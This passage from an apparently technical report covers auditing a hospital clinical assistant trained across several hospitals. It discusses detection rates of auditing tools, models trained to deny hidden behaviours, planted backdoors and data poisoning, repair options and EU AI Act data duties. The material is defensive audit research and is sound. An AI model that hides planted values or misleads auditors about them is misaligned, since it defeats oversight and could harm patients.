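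In AuditBench, the benefit of adding a second tool depends on whether it misses the same cases as the first. Nearly every tool did badly on the models that had learned from conversations and then received the stronger denial training, so a second tool would have helped little with those. But plain chat and Petri tended to miss different behaviours. Each found about 60% of cases, averaged over the animal-welfare behaviour and the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. If the outcomes of separate runs are independent, one run of each would together find 85%, slightly more than the 84% obtained by multiplying their average miss rates.

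The auditor should look for checks that fail for different reasons. Searching the notes on site and questioning the assistant are a suitable pair, because the search does not depend on how the assistant behaves and the questioning does not depend on whether a hospital ran the search honestly. Several searches of the same archive are a poorer combination, because a hospital that supplied a cleaned copy would defeat them all, unless attestation linked that copy to the training run.

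The developer can also measure how much the checks overlap in what they miss. It could fine-tune 20 copies of the starting model on public clinical text, plant a different tendency in each, run all the checks on every copy, and count the copies in which every check misses the planted tendency. Even if that number were zero, the checks could still jointly miss up to about 14% of such tendencies, at 95% confidence. The test would also provide little evidence about tendencies unlike the ones planted.

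The parties also need to agree in advance on what happens when only one of the five checks flags a problem, since 23% of sound models would set off at least one if the checks are independent.

### Choosing between release, restriction and repair

Whether 0.9% is low enough depends on what the assistant will do. Suppose that releasing an assistant with a hidden value would do 200 times as much harm as releasing a sound one would do good. Release then breaks even when the chance of a hidden value is 1 in 201, or about 0.5%. Since 0.9% is above that, one clean result from the better check is not enough. If the assistant only drafts letters for a doctor to sign, the ratio might be 80, which raises the break-even point to about 1.2%. A clean result would then justify release if it came from the better check, but not from the weaker one. The hospitals and their regulator should set these ratios,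 since an auditor has no special authority to decide how much harm is acceptable.

A developer can still use a model that has not been cleared for full release by restricting the assistant's domain or powers. The developer could block questions about drugs, or keep the assistant from placing orders. A doctor who signs each letter would notice an out-of-place gardening tip, but probably not that the assistant recommends surgery in 27% of cases rather than 18%. The developer can restrict the model under any training arrangement as long as it controls access to the model. After federated averaging, each hospital also has a copy of the weights, so the restriction needs the hospitals' agreement.

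If the evidence points to one hospital, the developer can drop its contribution. This is easiest in a model built like FlexOlmo, where it means removing one expert. In federated averaging, the developer could subtract the hospital's saved updates, but the result is only approximate, because the other hospitals computed their later updates on a model that the faulty notes had already influenced. Under secure aggregation, the developer would have to repeat the training without that hospital. In each case, the assistant loses whatever it learned only from that hospital's notes, and the mixture of training data changes, so the new model needs its own audit. For example, if a supplier's template appears in 30,000 of 100,000 notes and the developer drops a hospital with 20,000 notes that never used the template, its share rises from 30% to 37.5%.

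Returning to an earlier checkpoint makes sense when the fault appeared in a known round and the developer saved models from before that round. It is quick and needs no data. The developer should go back well before the first visible symptom, because Biswas and colleagues found that a backdoor can spread unnoticed for many rounds. Operators of a trusted execution environment can return only to checkpoints that the program released.

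Retraining is the most thorough repair if somebody has found and removed the cause of the fault. Otherwise, retraining on the same data is likely to reproduce the fault. The data must also still be available, so retraining is more feasible with permanent hospital archives or licensed corpora than with encrypted uploads whose keys expire after a month.

The developer or auditor can also ask for more access before deciding, but this is worth the delay only if the result could change the decision. For the marigold backdoor, another thousand questions would not change it, but permission to run one program on the notes might. Hospitals can grant that permission at any time, and a corpus owner can amend its licence. In a system like Google's, however, an auditor can run only what the access policy already allows.

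### EU duties on training data

Some of these decisions will soon have a legal side, because the EU's AI Act is based on the assumption that somebody has examined the training data. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's main duties, which cover high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as certain biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices. The hospital assistant would probably fall in the second group if its advice on treatment makes it a medical device that needs outside assessment. A tool that only formats letters might not be high-risk.

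The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the data-governance rule as amended. The rule covers the data's origin, cleaning and labelling, the assumptions behind it and any gaps. It also requires an examination for biases that could affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The datasets must suit the system's purpose, adequately represent the people it will serve, and be as complete and accurate as possible. A values audit covers more than this, including an assistant's preference for one of two equally good drugs, which may harm nobody's health or rights. The Commission's *Article 15* adds a duty to take measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning.

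Article 10 does not specify that the developer's own staff must examine the data, and the Act's preamble partly supports a flexible reading. The Commission's *Recital 69* accepts technology "that permits algorithms to be brought to the data", a good description of federated learning, but the data-governance duties still apply. Under *Recital 67* in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's edition, the requirement for complete and error-free data should not affect the use of privacy-preserving techniques, and developers may use certified third parties to verify data governance and dataset integrity.

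A developer who cannot read the notes could therefore try to comply through the people who can:

- Each hospital examines its own archive by a common written procedure and gives the developer a record of the origin, preparation and known gaps of its notes.
- Attested programs count errors and measure how well the archive represents different groups of patients, and link the results to the data used in training.
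- A certified third party checks the hospitals' work.
- The developer screens updates for signs of poisoning and records what it excluded.

Checks for bias may need sensitive information such as ethnicity or health. The Omnibus added Article 4a, which already applies and lets developers process such data for this purpose if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. Other parties must not receive or access the data, so a program that stays inside each hospital fits the rule more easily than one that copies notes elsewhere. The developer must delete data processed under Article 4a once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, so it should not count on having that copy for a later audit.

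Official access to the data is harder to arrange. Under the Commission's *Article 74*, developers must give market surveillance authorities full access to training data when they need it for their work, remotely if appropriate. The Commission's *Annex 7* gives similar access to notified bodies, the organisations that assess products such as medical devices before sale. Team-NB, the association of medical-device notified bodies, expects access to manufacturers' datasets within data-protection law and, if necessary, independent datasets for further tests, according to its position paper *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The hospitals' developer cannot hand over notes it does not hold, so it needs each hospital to promise in writing to give these bodies access. Even then, the bodies cannot inspect the training data if its keys have expired and nobody kept another copy.

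Article 74 protects source code more than data. An authority may demand the code only if it needs it to assess the system and checks based on the data and documentation have proved insufficient. This order suits a developer whose data is accessible and whose code is secret, but in a system like Google's, the code is public and the data is inaccessible.

The Act also requires the developer of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, components or services to agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer needs. The Omnibus added fines for breaching this duty. An owner who trains an expert for a shared model supplies a component, and so seems clearly covered. The Act's list does not mention datasets, so a publisher who only licenses its archive may not be covered. The developer should therefore put the same terms in the licence.

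Nobody can yet be sure what evidence will satisfy Article 10. Companies that follow the harmonised standards for high-risk systems are presumed to comply, but only one of those standards had appeared by October 2026, and it concerns quality management, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The Commission may also limit some of the duties, including those in Article 10, for products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify where.

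An assistant on the market before August 2028 will be exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. It seems unclear whether further training on new notes would count as a significant change.

Publishing a summary of training content is a separate duty. It applies to general-purpose models, so it would cover the developer's starting model if the developer offers that model in the EU, but not necessarily the specialised assistant. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (European Commission, 2025).

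The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for what developers must publish. Because developers only have to summarise the content, not release it, they could probably complete much of the form from contracts, provenance records and totals that data owners supply. For the same reason, a reader could learn from the summary that a model was trained on licensed case reports, but not that those reports praise one implant.

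### What an audit report should disclose

A reader of the audit report should be able to repeat the arithmetic and disagree with it. For the hospital assistant, the report needs at least the following:

- **Access held.** The auditor states which models, updates and programs it could use, for which stage of training, and who granted the access. "Full access to the model" is ambiguous if the auditor had the weights but no individual updates.
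- **Checks run.** For each check, the report gives the threshold, the number of suspicions tested, and the rates of detection and false alarm on models or notes with known answers. It also gives the size of effect the check could have missed. With 300 questions to each model, for instance, the auditor would miss a six-point rise in recommendations of surgery about half the time.
- **Checks not run.** The auditor lists the faults that no check covered and gives the reason, distinguishing checks that were impossible from those that a contract forbade or nobody requested.
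- **Assumptions about contributors.** These include how many hospitals could be hostile, whether they could work together, and whether the auditor took their programs' results or provenance records on trust. If the developer used a median to combine updates, the conclusion depends on at most two of the five being hostile.
- **Conditions for repeating the audit.** The report identifies the starting model, the final weights and, where possible, the dataset by their hashes, and gives the last date on which somebody could rerun each check on the data.

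Signed evidence would let readers verify some of this themselves. In the system Chantasantitam and colleagues designed, the verifier does not have to take part while the operation runs, so a regulator could examine the evidence later without seeing the notes. They also suggest using such evidence to support public documents that describe a model or dataset.

The report should list the events that would make it no longer valid. New training, a new contributor or a different starting model would each produce a model that nobody has audited. Giving the assistant new powers wouldn't change the model, but it would change how much harm a hidden value could do, so the hospitals would have to reconsider how much risk is acceptable. An incident, such as a doctor's report of an odd gardening tip, should also reopen the audit.
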